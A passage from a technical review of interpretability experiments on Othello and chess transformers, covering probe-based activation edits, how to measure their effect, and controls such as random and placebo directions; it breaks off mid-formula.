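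*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tests the idea on a larger scale. The researchers used decision trees, which predict a neuron's activity from a short series of yes-or-no questions about what is on a square, which move came last and which discs it flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%).

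The other neurons may still follow rules. Each decision tree could check at most four conditions in a row, but a move that flips three discs along a line depends on five squares: the empty one, the three with enemy discs and the one with the friendly disc at the end. A tree limited to four checks can't fully describe that rule. But the researchers also point to earlier evidence that part of the network handles flips without using such rules.

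They then checked whether the neurons do what the trees predict. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal and switched off the neurons that matched one of them. They compared positions where only the targeted pattern applied with positions where only the other one did. The method worked less well on the 12 squares around the centre. On the remaining squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the targeted pattern and 0.76% of positions with the other pattern.

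The tenfold difference is good evidence that these neurons respond to particular patterns. But in more than nine out of ten positions with the targeted pattern, the move kept more than 1% of its original probability. The researchers conclude that the network must also have other ways to predict these moves.

### What each account predicts about errors

Some comments under Lin and colleagues' post argue that local rules may be close to the best solution for a transformer of this depth. Since the network can't replay the game move by move, it has to combine partial information about many squares at once. One commenter compares this to an electronic circuit that adds two numbers in a few steps. Each part performs a simple local operation, but together they add correctly every time. A network that uses local rules can therefore be reliable if the rules cover every case.

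Stratified probe scores can help to answer that question, because the accounts predict different errors:

| Comparison | Many rules learned separately | One general method, limited by depth |
|---|---|---|
| Rare and common patterns of equal difficulty | More errors on rare patterns | Similar error rates |
| Discs with short and long histories of flips, in equally common patterns | More errors where rules conflict or none applies | Errors increase with the length of the history |
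| A pattern and its mirror image, after removing most examples of one from training | Errors increase mainly for the one that is now rare | Errors stay similar for both |

If local rules are close to the best possible solution, a network trained on too little data should make more errors on rare patterns than on common ones. With enough data, that difference should disappear, and most remaining errors should be on boards that need more steps than the network has layers. Adding layers should then help more than adding training games.

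Illegal moves are too rare to test these predictions well. Garg's 34 illegal moves are too few to divide usefully among 1,036 patterns. Probe errors are much more common. At 99.6% per-square accuracy, the same 58,992 positions would contain about 15,000 misread squares. Some patterns may still hardly ever occur in random games, which is a reason to also search deliberately for failures, as *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* does for chess.

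## Editing the decoded board to see whether the network uses it

Editing the activations tests whether later layers use the board that a probe reads from them. The edit makes the activations represent a board B′ instead of the real board B. The list of moves stays the same, so any change in the predictions must come from the edit. If the network relies on what the probe reads, it should predict the moves that are legal on B′.

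### Test cases and legal-move error

An edit is only informative if B and B′ allow different moves. After Black opens at C4 in the federation's sample game, White can play C3, C5 or E3. Suppose an edit changes D4 from black to white. C5 and E3 stay legal, C3 becomes illegal, and B4, D6 and F4 become legal. If the edit works, the network should stop predicting C3 and start predicting B4, D6 and F4.

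The network's top prediction is a poor test of this, because C5 and E3 are legal on both boards and an unedited network could pick one of them. Li and colleagues therefore used the legal-move error:

1. Count the legal moves on B′ and call the number *N*.
2. Take the network's *N* most probable moves.
3. Add the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missing from them.

In the example, *N* is 5. An unedited network would rank C3, C5 and E3 highest, followed by two moves with almost no probability. If those two are also illegal on B′, the top five include three illegal moves and omit three legal ones (B4, D6 and F4), so the error is 6.

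Both lists have *N* moves, so every illegal move takes the place of a legal one and each mistake counts twice. An average error of 0.12 therefore means that at most 6% of the test cases contained any mistake.

Li and colleagues built two sets of 1,000 test cases, one with positions reachable by legal play and one with unreachable positions. The D4 example belongs in the second set, because Black's first move always flips a disc. Unreachable boards are a harder test, since training can't have included anything like them. The edits in these tests changed the legality of only 2.12 moves on average.

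Lee and colleagues tested only edits that changed the set of legal moves, as did Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*. Including edits that leave the legal moves unchanged makes the average error misleadingly low. If a quarter of the edits are like this, a method that does nothing is still right on that quarter.

### Gradient descent through a nonlinear probe

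Li and colleagues kept the weights of their trained nonlinear probe fixed and adjusted the activations until its output fitted B′:

1. Run the network up to a chosen starting layer and take the activation vector *x* for the latest move.
2. Compute the loss *L*, which is large when the probe gives the contents of B′ a low probability.
3. Move *x* a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat:

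*x*′ = *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*,

where *α* is the step size.

4. Run the next layer, edit its output in the same way, and continue up to the last layer.

The edit may also disturb squares that should stay the same. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding the loss on all the other squares, multiplied by a weight *β*. As they raised *β* from 0 to 0.9, the average error varied between 0.19 and 0.77 with no clear trend, so the penalty didn't reliably help.

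### Adding a linear probe's direction

With a linear probe, the edit is a single addition. Nanda and colleagues used

*x*′ = *x* + *αw*,

where *w* is the list of 512 weights that the probe uses for the new contents of the square. To hand an opponent's disc to the player to move, they added that square's "player to move" direction at every layer. To erase the disc, they added the "empty" direction.

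Lee and colleagues first divided *w* by its length, so *α* is the distance the vector moves. They also edited several squares at once by adding one vector per square, and the errors stayed close to zero.

The addition raises the probe's score for the new contents by *α* times the squared length of *w*. It also changes the score of every other square whose direction overlaps with *w*, which is one way an edit can have side effects. An edit can add the new direction alone or also subtract the old one. The second option is better defined, because a probe's answers depend only on the differences between its directions.

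### Deleting the piece a chess network was about to move

Karvonen designed a chess test in which an unedited network should do badly:

1. Ask the network for its next move and note the piece, such as a pawn on C2.
2. Remove that piece from the real board to get B′.
3. Subtract the probe's "my pawn on C2" direction from the activations.
4. Draw five moves from the edited network, each with the probability the network gives it.
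5. Count how many are legal on B′.

Karvonen did this for 5,000 positions. Adding the "empty square" direction as well worked, but less well than the subtraction alone.

### Share of the gap closed

These tests use different measures and start from different baselines. They become easier to compare when each result is expressed as the share of the gap that the edit closes:

share of the gap closed = (edited − unedited) ÷ (perfect − unedited).

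"Unedited" is the unaltered network's score when its predictions are compared with B′. A perfect legal-move error is 0. For the chess networks, a fair ceiling is how often they choose legal moves on the real board without any edit.

| Edit | Unedited | Edited | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, change a disc's colour, reachable positions | 2.68 errors | 0.12 | (2.68 − 0.12) ÷ 2.68 = 96% |
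| The same, unreachable positions | 2.59 errors | 0.06 | (2.59 − 0.06) ÷ 2.59 = 98% |
| Nanda and colleagues, change a disc's owner | 2.723 errors | 0.10 | (2.723 − 0.10) ÷ 2.723 = 96% |
| Nanda and colleagues, erase a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.02 | (2.73 − 0.02) ÷ 2.73 = 99% |
| Nanda and colleagues, remove "just flipped" | 1.686 errors | 0.486 | (1.686 − 0.486) ÷ 1.686 = 71% |
| Karvonen, delete a piece, 16 layers | 40.5% legal | 92.0% | (92.0 − 40.5) ÷ (99.9 − 40.5) = 87% |
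| Karvonen, delete a piece, 8 layers | 41.0% legal | 90.4% | (90.4 − 41.0) ÷ (99.8 − 41.0) = 84% |

The edits to Othello discs close nearly the whole gap, so Othello-GPT must use something very close to what the probes read. The editing method makes little difference. On the cases that Nanda and colleagues used, the gradient method left 0.12 errors and the addition left 0.10. The edits also work about equally well whether or not a game could reach the edited board. Brodjian and colleagues later checked this by exhaustive search, using about 1,000 single-disc changes after real openings of 20 moves, 555 of which gave a board that no game could reach.

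For the "just flipped" result, Nanda and colleagues used a different kind of edit. They picked a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the direction for "flipped", without changing the directions for its owner. The predictions then mostly fitted a board on which that disc had not flipped, although 29% of the gap remained. So the network uses this feature too. One possible reason for the remaining gap is that the activations already store the disc's new owner separately, and the edit doesn't change that.

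The percentages also depend on how agreement is measured. Legal-move error ignores how the network divides probability among its top moves. Suppose B′ has ten legal moves and the edited network gives them between 5% and 15% each. The legal-move error is zero, although a perfect prediction would give each move 10%. Brodjian and colleagues compared the full probabilities, and on their own Othello network the gradient method closed only 72% of the gap. Most of the difference from 96% probably comes from this stricter measure.

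### What the chess edits changed

Taking one of a player's own pieces off the board leaves most of that player's other moves legal. A network would therefore score well on Karvonen's test if it merely stopped moving the pawn on C2, without treating the square as empty.

Karvonen's other figures show that the edited networks also chose moves that are legal only with the piece removed. Of the edited 16-layer network's moves, 85.4% were legal on the original board, so 14.6% were illegal there, but only 8.0% were illegal on B′. At least 14.6 − 8.0 = 6.6% of its moves were therefore illegal with the piece in place and legal without it. These are moves onto or through the vacated square, such as a queen going from D3 to C2. The same calculation gives at least 8.6% for the 8-layer network.

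The edits also had side effects. After Karvonen deleted the pawn on C2, the probe no longer found it there, but its readings for the other pawns became less distinct. The probe's directions for pawns on different squares probably overlap, so subtracting one lowers the scores for the others.

### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, ran the same kind of deletion about 500,000 times. Their chess network has 12 layers and reads each move as a start square and an end square. Instead of drawing moves, they added up the probability on every output that could form part of a legal move:

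legal move probability mass = Σ *y*ᵥ, summed over all outputs *v* that are legal on the chosen board,

where *y*ᵥ is the probability of output *v*. If a network gives 60% to a bishop, 25% to a knight and 15% to a pawn, deleting the bishop leaves a mass of 40%, provided the other moves are still legal. Drawing moves at random, as Karvonen did, estimates nearly the same quantity, and the unedited baselines are almost identical.

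| Edit | Mass on legal moves |
|---|---|
| None, compared with the original board | 99.7% |
| None, compared with B′ | 41.0% |
| Linear probe, compared with B′ | 88.8% |
| Sparse autoencoder, compared with B′ | about 41% |

The linear probes closed about 81% of the gap: (88.8 − 41.0) ÷ (99.7 − 41.0). The figure is approximate because the baseline, 41.0, comes from a second batch of positions. A random vector of the same length barely changed the network's predictions.

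The abstract reports that linear edits had an 88% success rate and sparse autoencoders "yielded only 41%". The score without any edit is also 41%, so the autoencoders barely improved on it, though the abstract makes them seem to work nearly half the time. Davis and colleagues found the improvement statistically significant but say it is too small to matter.

The researchers tried two ways of getting a direction from an autoencoder. One trains a linear probe on the autoencoder's features and converts the probe's weights back into a direction in activation space. The other takes the average features when a piece is on a square and subtracts the average when it isn't. Probes based on the autoencoders classified at most 88% of squares correctly, compared with 95% for ordinary linear probes. This lower accuracy doesn't fully explain why edits using the autoencoder directions failed, because ordinary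 probes produced effective edits at layer 3, where they classified only 90% of squares correctly.

Davis and colleagues also tried an edit that moves the opponent's pieces. After White plays E2 to E4 and Black plays D7 to D5, the network assigned a 75.8% probability to moves by White's E4 pawn, which can capture on D5. The edit put Black's D5 pawn back on D7 and moved the E7 pawn to E5, where it blocks White's pawn. The probability of moving the E4 pawn then fell to almost nothing, and the probability of moving the D2 pawn rose to 76%. This is a single example, but the edit removes none of White's pieces, so it avoids the loophole in the deletion test.

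In the January 2026 preprint of the same paper, Davis and colleagues broke down the results for Black's pieces by square. Edits worked consistently on most squares, but were least successful when deleting a black queen from White's back rank, especially from A1. Davis and colleagues suggest a link with pawn promotion, since Black's pawns promote on that rank. Even without edits, most of the network's illegal moves come right after promotions.

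### Choosing the layers

Li and colleagues used their probes to follow one edit through the network. They changed the colour of the disc on C4 after layer 5, but after layer 6 the probe again read the original colour. When they repeated the edit at each later layer, the network no longer reversed it.

The reversal is possible because an edit changes only the vector for the latest move. The vectors for earlier moves still encode the real game, and the next layer can recompute the original colour from them. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers before the predictions changed. They suggest that information from earlier layers may remain in the edited vector, or the network may repair damage to its own computations.

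Starting the edits at too early or too late a layer also causes problems. The first layers don't yet hold a reliable board, so edits there can do harm. In the last layers, an edit can change the board that the probe reads, but too few layers remain for the network to turn that change into new moves. Li and colleagues got their best results by starting at layer 4 and editing five layers.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that the board can be read from one layer, but controlling the network's record of the board can require edits to more than one, because the network builds and uses that record across several layers. They also note that editing a single layer of Othello-GPT had some effect.

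Karvonen tested single-layer edits on the 8-layer chess network. This table converts the results to shares of the gap, using the baseline of 41.0% and the ceiling of 99.8%:

| Layer edited | Legal on B′ | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −57% |
| 2 | 23.0% | −31% |
| 3 | 47.6% | 11% |
| 4 | 73.4% | 55% |
| 5 | 85.5% | 76% |
| 6 | 77.2% | 62% |
| 7 | 56.8% | 27% |
| 8 | 42.5% | 3% |

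Editing layer 5 alone does nearly as well as editing several layers, which closes 84% of the gap. (Karvonen's text calls layer 5 "layer 4", presumably counting from zero.) Editing the first two layers is worse than not editing at all, because it stops the network from choosing legal moves on either board. An experimenter who tried only layer 2 or layer 8 would wrongly conclude that the network does not use the board.

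Editing also works best at an earlier layer than reading does. Karvonen's probes for this network were most accurate at layer 6. The larger study, a preprint by Davis and colleagues, reports that probes were most accurate at layers 7 and 8 of 12, while edits worked best between layers 3 and 7. Their explanation is that by the layer where the board is easiest to read, the network has already begun using it. Editing only at the layer with the highest probe accuracy may therefore underestimate how much the network uses the board.

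Brodjian and colleagues found an even sharper cut-off in Othello, where edits to a single layer worked best after layers 4 and 5 of 8 and failed from layer 6 onward. In their network, the later layers compute the legal moves without drawing on earlier ones, which would explain why a single edit can survive if made at the right point.

### Setting the strength

If an edit is too weak, the predictions don't change. If it is too strong, it overwrites other information in the vector. Davis and colleagues set the strength in proportion to the size of the activations:

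*x*′ = *x* + *η* × ‖LayerNorm(*x*)‖ × *u*/‖*u*‖,

where *u* is the direction to add, ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector, and LayerNorm is the network's own step for rescaling activations to a standard size. They used *η* = 0.5 after testing a range of values. Much smaller values had little effect, and values above 5 made the network output nonsense. Their vectors have 768 numbers, so a rescaled vector has a length of about √768 ≈ 28 before any learned adjustment, and the edit adds a vector about half as long.

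The best strength also depends on how far the game has gone. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tried strengths from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05 on 500 games. They approximate the best value at move *x* by

*H*(*x*) = 0.3 + 0.7*e*⁻ˣ,

which falls from 0.56 at *x* = 1 to about 0.31 at *x* = 4 and then stays near 0.3. With a suitable strength such as 0.3, the mass on legal moves averaged 92% from the second move on, and it fell quickly outside a narrow range. The 88.8% in the 2026 study may be lower partly because 0.5 is too strong for most of the game.

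Another approach is to choose the strength that brings the probe's score for the deleted piece down to a fixed target. If the score is 6, the target is −10 and each unit of strength lowers the score by 4, the strength is (6 + 10) ÷ 4 = 4. Karvonen found that this approach worked 1 to 2 percentage points worse than using one strength for every position.

Tuning the strength separately for each test case gives much better results. Karvonen searched for a strength that produced legal moves in each position and reached about 98%, or 97% of the gap. That is an upper bound, because the search selected strengths by the same measure used to score them. Lee and colleagues also tuned the strength for each test case, trying ten values per edited square, or 1,000 combinations when three squares were edited. Their near-zero errors show that a suitable strength exists, but not that someone could choose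 it in advance.

The safest procedure is to choose the layers and strength on one set of games and report the results on another. Brodjian and colleagues checked their results this way, and their conclusions didn't change. *MetaOthello* (2026) instead adds the probe's direction at all eight layers with a fixed strength of 5, and warns that this may be more than necessary. That study trained networks on more than one set of Othello rules at once. A probe for the classic game could edit the board in a variant called DelFlank about as well as DelFlank's own probe, even though the two probes' directions were only moderately similar.

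### When a probe works and an edit fails

Brodjian and colleagues trained the same kind of network on standard Othello and three simpler versions. In two of them, players may place a disc next to any of their own discs. Two of them have no flips, so discs never change colour. The first column of numbers shows how much of the error of a simple guess a linear probe removes, and the others show the share of the gap closed by each type of edit:

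| Game | Probe | Linear probe edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 98% | 70% | 72% | 62% |
| Adjacent placement, with flips | 95% | 17% | 21% | 49% |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 99% | 19% | −1% | 26% |
| Standard placement, no flips | 100% | 0% | −1% | −1% |

The inverse map is a small network trained to produce an activation vector from a board. Brodjian and colleagues used it to overwrite the whole vector at one layer, which removes anything in the old vector that the board doesn't predict. In standard Othello, this still closed 62% of the gap. The later layers can therefore compute much of their output from the board alone, although they can still use the vectors for earlier moves.

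In the last game, a probe reads the board perfectly, but every edit fails. Without flips, the standard placement rule gives each square a fixed colour, so every game fills in the same pattern in a different order. The network never needs to record colours separately from squares. A probe can still decode the colours because they follow from which squares are full.

The results for the third game are harder to interpret. Its legal moves do depend on the colours, and the network predicts them almost perfectly, so it must use the colours in some form. Yet the edits based on probes failed. An inverse map trained only on positions after 20 moves worked on those positions but failed on positions where the other player was to move. A failed edit is therefore much weaker evidence than a successful one, because it can mean either that the network doesn't use the information or that the researchers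 wrote it in a form the network doesn't use.

### Latent saliency maps

Averages over many edits don't show which squares the network uses for a particular move. Li and colleagues measured this with latent saliency maps:

1. Choose a legal move and record its probability, *p*₀.
2. Edit one square's contents in the activations and record the move's new probability, *p*ₛ.
3. Give the square the score *S*ₛ = *p*₀ − *p*ₛ.
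4. Undo the edit and repeat for the other squares.

Squares with high scores are the ones the prediction depends on. For the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares whose discs make the move legal. For the championship network, many other squares also had high scores, as one would expect of a network that predicts good moves and not just legal ones.

A square can get a low score even when the network uses it. Suppose Black can play A4 because B4 and C4 are white and D4 is black, and the network gives each of the ten legal moves a probability of 10%. If an edit makes B4 black, A4 no longer encloses anything, so its probability should fall to zero and B4 gets a score of 0.10. If an edit makes C4 black instead, A4 still encloses B4 and remains legal. If the same edit makes two other moves illegal, A4's probability rises to 12.5%, and C4 gets a score of −0.025.

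Erasing C4 would avoid this, because an empty square breaks the line and makes A4 illegal. Nanda and colleagues' "empty" direction makes this edit possible.

A move that encloses discs in two directions causes another problem. If A4 also captures a white disc on A5, changing any single disc in either line leaves A4 legal. Both lines then get low scores even if the network checks both. Editing one disc in each line at the same time would reveal whether it does, but would require many more edits. Li and colleagues left the problem to later work.

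Li and colleagues present the maps as pictures, but the maps could also be used for measurement. For every square, an Othello program can check whether the same change would make the move illegal on the real board. Comparing those results with the scores would give the share of relevant squares that the network uses and the share of irrelevant squares that wrongly affect it.

### Squares and features the edits don't test

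Choosing only edits that change the legal moves leaves out every square whose contents don't currently affect those moves. If all the lines through a disc are full, its colour can't affect any move, now or later. A network could stop tracking that colour without predicting an illegal move, and no edit scored on legal moves would reveal this.

Other discs do not affect the player to move but will matter on the next turn. The network may already record them, since later positions can use the activations from earlier ones. Brodjian and colleagues point out that their measure covers only the next prediction, and the other tests here have the same limit. Reporting how many edits were discarded, and on which squares, would show how much of the board a result covers.

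The tests also cover only the edited features. In the Othello experiments, the edits change a disc's owner, erase a disc or remove the "just flipped" feature, but never change whose turn it is. The chess edits delete or move pieces, but don't change castling rights or en passant. The chess edits therefore test at most the 64 square labels among the 71 labels that decide which moves are legal.

Linear probes can read castling rights, so the same method could test whether the network uses them. An experimenter would choose positions in which the network gives castling a substantial probability, subtract the direction for that right from the network's activations, and leave the king and rook where they are. If the network uses the encoded right, the probability of castling should fall to near zero, and the other moves should keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

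## Checking that an edit changed only what it was meant to change

An edit can produce the expected moves for the wrong reason. A large edit may disturb the network broadly in a way that happens to raise the score. It may also act through a related concept, or create a signal that the network never produces by itself.

The first explanation is unlikely for Othello edits. In the D4 example, the edited network has to rank five particular moves above the 54 other empty squares, and five squares picked at random would be right about once in five million tries. Karvonen's chess test is easier to pass by accident, because anything that stops the network from moving the deleted piece raises the score. The other two explanations are harder to rule out in either game.

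### An edit that works through an unused pathway

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small worked example of a signal that a network never produces by itself. A vector of four numbers feeds three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

- unit 1: 0.75*x*₁ + 0.25*x*₂ + 0.5*x*₄ − 0.5
- unit 2: *x*₂ − 0.5
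- unit 3: *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃ − *x*₄

The network answers "A" if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural vectors. The edit adds the average A vector minus the average B vector, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
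| First B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits change the answer to A. The first works only through unit 3, which no natural vector activates, so we learn nothing from its success about how the network normally recognises A. The second works through unit 1, which a natural A vector also activates.

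Grant and colleagues suggest two safeguards, checking which units the edit activates and moving the edited vector to the nearest point between natural A vectors. In this example, only the first distinguishes the two edits. The second moves both edited vectors to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units output zero, so it also rejects the edit that worked through unit 1.

Othello allows a more direct comparison when real games can reach the edited board, because the edited activations can be compared with those the network produces in these games. Grant and colleagues used natural vectors like these as targets when fitting edits in a synthetic task. This cut the distance between edited and natural vectors from 0.032 to 0.007, and the edits still succeeded more than 99% of the time. They warn that a smaller distance reduces the risk of activating an unused pathway but doesn't remove it.

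### Five controls

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| No edit | The network would have made the same predictions anyway |
| Random direction of equal length | Any push of this size has the same effect |
| Placebo direction of equal length | The effect comes from a related or broader concept |
| Reading all the other squares after the edit | The edit changed more of the board than intended |
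| A range of strengths | The effect appears only when the push is unnaturally large |

The first control would have caught the misleading 41% for sparse autoencoders, which was also the score without an edit.

A random direction is an easy control to beat. In a space of 512 dimensions, a random vector has on average only 2/512 of its squared length, or about 6% of its length, in the two directions that a probe uses for one square. Adding it therefore barely changes the probe's reading of that square. Beating this control shows only that the edit's effect isn't general damage.

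Steering in a random direction can also change a model's output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to steer a language model's stories towards or away from events labelled "social". A random direction lowered the rate of such events by 6.6 percentage points at a strength of 16, and by 7.8 points at 32, compared with no steering. The chosen direction still moved the rate by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one. However, the test used only one random direction, so it doesn't show how much the effects of random directions vary. Using a few dozen would give a range to compare with the effect of the edit.

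*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) shows a good way to report strengths. It lists how far a language model's predictions moved, measured by KL divergence (zero if two sets of probabilities are identical), next to the figures for a random direction:

| Strength | Chosen direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| 25 | 0.117 | 0.065 |
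| 30 | 0.170 | 0.095 |
| 40 | 0.303 | 0.181 |

At every strength, the random direction changed the predictions more than half as much as the chosen direction did, so the total amount of change is a poor sign that an edit did something specific.

The differences a game network produces between positions also give a natural scale for the strength of an edit. Suppose activations along a probe's direction differ by 8 units, on average, between positions where D4 belongs to the opponent and positions where it belongs to the player to move. An edit that works at 8 units imitates this difference, while one that starts to work only at 40 units is five times too large to do so.

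### Reading the rest of the board

A probe can't confirm an edit made with its own direction at the same layer, because adding the direction raises the probe's score for that answer whatever the network does. Its scores for other answers can still show side effects at that layer. Adding *αw*, where *w* is the direction and *α* is the strength of the edit, changes the score of an answer with direction *w*′ by *α*(*w* · *w*′). If both directions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.1, an edit of strength 5 changes the other score by 0.5. Repeating the edit at eight layers could change it by a total of 4, if the directions stay similar and the network corrects nothing.

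Later layers need their own probes because the network may undo the edit, as Li and colleagues saw, or spread it to other squares. The two summary figures are the number of other squares whose reading changed and the share of boards that the probes read exactly as B′. The second is stricter, just as whole-board accuracy is stricter than per-square accuracy.

### The pin study

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, shows why placebo directions are necessary. It examines a 270-million-parameter chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without searching ahead. Because the network receives the board as input, the paper tests a feature that must be derived from it, the absolute pin. In an absolute pin, the piece behind the pinned one is the king, so the rules forbid the pinned piece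 to leave the line of attack.

A linear probe detected pins far better than three baselines: a probe on the raw board, a probe on an untrained copy of the network, and a probe trained on random labels. The network therefore makes pins easier to detect than they are in its input.

The researchers then edited the activations along the pin direction, using the average difference between positions with and without a pin. This often changed the network's estimate of the chance of winning, which it gives as one of several ranges, or "buckets". So far, the evidence for pins resembles the evidence for the Othello board.

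The placebo was a direction for a broader concept, king–slider alignment. A slider is a bishop, rook or queen, and it is aligned with the enemy king if it could attack the king on an otherwise empty board. Every absolute pin involves such an alignment, but many alignments involve no pin, for instance when two pieces stand in between. At the same strength, the placebo had a larger effect than the pin direction. The two directions were nearly at right angles, so the placebo wasn't simply pushing along the pin direction.

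This doesn't prove that the network ignores pins, because it could use both features and respond more strongly to alignment. But a large change in the estimate is no longer evidence that the network uses pins in particular. A more specific test would check whether the pin edit lowers the scores of the moves that the pin forbids and leaves the other scores unchanged.

The network's recommended move also rarely changed, even though the bucket often did. Suppose its estimates for three moves are 54%, 51% and 40%, and an edit lowers each by 3 points. With buckets one point wide, every estimate changes bucket, but the first move still has the highest estimate. An experimenter who checks only whether the buckets changed would report a complete success.

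The probe and the edit also worked best at different layers, both in this network and in a version with 9 million parameters. The paper concludes that probe accuracy, random-direction controls and bucket changes can each overstate how much a feature affects behaviour.

If an edit changes the owner of the disc on D4, the placebos could include edits along the direction for "D4 is occupied" and the direction for the owner of C4. Othello makes the comparison with C4 unusually clear, because changing the owner of C4 gives a board with its own set of legal moves. After each owner edit, the network's predicted moves should match the legal moves on the board with that change better than those on the board with the other change.

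### The knight-fork series

The choice of test positions can mislead in the same way as a missing placebo. A 2026 series of posts, starting with *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork*, studied Maia-3, a chess network that imitates human players and takes the board as input. The author chose 100 positions in which a knight could attack the king and queen at once, then switched off the attention heads in one layer, one at a time. Switching off one of these heads made the network stop preferring the fork in 62 positions, while switching off any other head in the layer did so in at most 11.

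The author now thinks the head adjusts the scores of knight moves according to the threats they make, mostly by lowering the scores of pointless ones. The author first interpreted it as a fork detector, but every position in the original tests involved a knight move. Removing the head lowered the scores of knight forks by nearly 3, measured before the network converts scores to probabilities. When the author tried 250 forks by pawns, removing it raised the fork's score by 0.10 on average. For knight moves that forked nothing, removing the head lowered the scores of good attacking moves by 0.67 and raised those of aimless ones by 0.78.

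Comparing the head with other heads had ruled out general damage but couldn't show which feature of the positions mattered. Finding that out required testing positions that had the same tactic with another piece, and the same piece without the tactic. An Othello researcher could make the same mistake by testing the direction for "D4 belongs to the opponent" only where D4 has just flipped. Also testing it where D4 has belonged to the opponent for several moves would separate ownership from having just flipped.

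### Adding a feature and removing it

Adding a direction tests whether the signal is enough to change the predictions (sufficiency), while removing it tests whether the network does worse without it (necessity). A network with two copies of the board might respond to a change in either copy, yet predict just as well with one removed. Conversely, a network may need its record of castling rights to castle, but adding a right will have no effect while a bishop stands between the king and rook.

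The successful Othello and chess edits mostly test sufficiency, including those that delete a piece. They replace "pawn on C2" with "C2 is empty", which is a different answer. To remove the information, an experimenter has to give the activations the same value along the direction in every position. The usual formula is

*z*′ = *z* − (*z* · *ŵ*)*ŵ*,

where *z* is the activation vector and *ŵ* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. This sets the component along *ŵ* to zero, which may itself be unnatural. If the component is normally 5 with a pawn on C2 and 9 without one, the network has never received a zero there. Setting the component to its average over ordinary positions avoids the problem.

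In removal tests, the probability of each move is a better measure of damage than legal-move error, which is not sensitive enough. In one example from *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, switching off neurons lowered the score of the legal move D1 from 8.56 to 4.05. If the other scores stay the same, D1's odds against any other move fall about 90-fold. But the illegal moves scored about 2.19, so D1 still ranked above them and the legal-move error didn't change.

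Spies and colleagues compared the two kinds of test in their maze transformers, using 200 examples for each connection between cells. They added a connection by setting its feature to the highest value they had observed, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. Adding connections was generally more effective, and they suggest that the networks rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence.

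In the network that uses two features per connection, additions worked in 35% of cases and removals never worked. The mazes used for the removals had more connections than the training mazes did, and the network couldn't solve them even before the edit, so the failures don't show that the features were unnecessary. A removal test needs examples that the unedited network gets right.

### Removing decodable features from a puzzle solver

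Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, ran removal tests on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with 27 million parameters that solves Sudoku and mazes. The network improves its answer over 16 rounds and carries two sets of activations, the high-level and low-level states, from each round to the next.

Linear probes on the final high-level state detected broken row, column and box rules in Sudoku with about 88% accuracy, and valid maze paths with 95.7%. The 88% is impressive only if violations are common. Rodrigues and Kang then removed the probes' directions with the formula above and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. Both removals had similarly small effects.

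The states themselves do matter, since switching off the high-level state in every round lowered accuracy on Sudoku cells by 19.3 percentage points and the share of valid maze paths by 32.5 points. The researchers couldn't identify which parts of the state were responsible using sparse autoencoders. Removing the 50 most active autoencoder features lowered the Sudoku score by 3.63 points, while removing 50 random features lowered it by 3.40. In mazes, the drops were 2.99 and 3.35 points. The difference between the most active and random features wasn't statistically significant in either task. Because the researchers ranked features by activity rather than by their effect on the answer, they could have missed a smaller, more important set.

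Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the probes' directions have no special causal role in the network. Their result supports this for the directions they removed, but it is weaker evidence that the network doesn't use the information, because other directions may also carry it. The network also receives the puzzle again in every round, so it can recompute what they removed. A probe trained on the activations after the removal would show whether the information was gone.

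### What an accuracy of 33% means

In its search for a second copy of the board, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* checked whether an edit changed only what it was meant to change. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is lower than the score of about 47% from always answering "empty".

Separate probes for each square could do slightly better still without any information. All the empty squares are among the 60 outside the centre, and on average half of those are empty over a full game. Probes that always answered "empty" for those 60 squares and always named the same player for each central square would be right at least 50% of the time.

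The new probe therefore fitted the data badly, unless the 33% gives the three classes equal weight. One possible reason is that the probe has no constant term. To predict "empty" every time, it would need a direction in which the activations hardly vary.

The standard for complete removal is linear guardedness. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) defines it, activations meet this standard if no linear predictor with a constant term achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant answer. Removing a probe's directions doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a feature *y* is 1 or −1, a nuisance *n* is ½ or −½ at random, and the activations are *x*₁ = *y* + *n* and *x*₂ = *n*. A probe can read *y* perfectly as *x*₁ − *x*₂. Removing that direction leaves only

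*x*₁ + *x*₂ = *y* + 2*n*,

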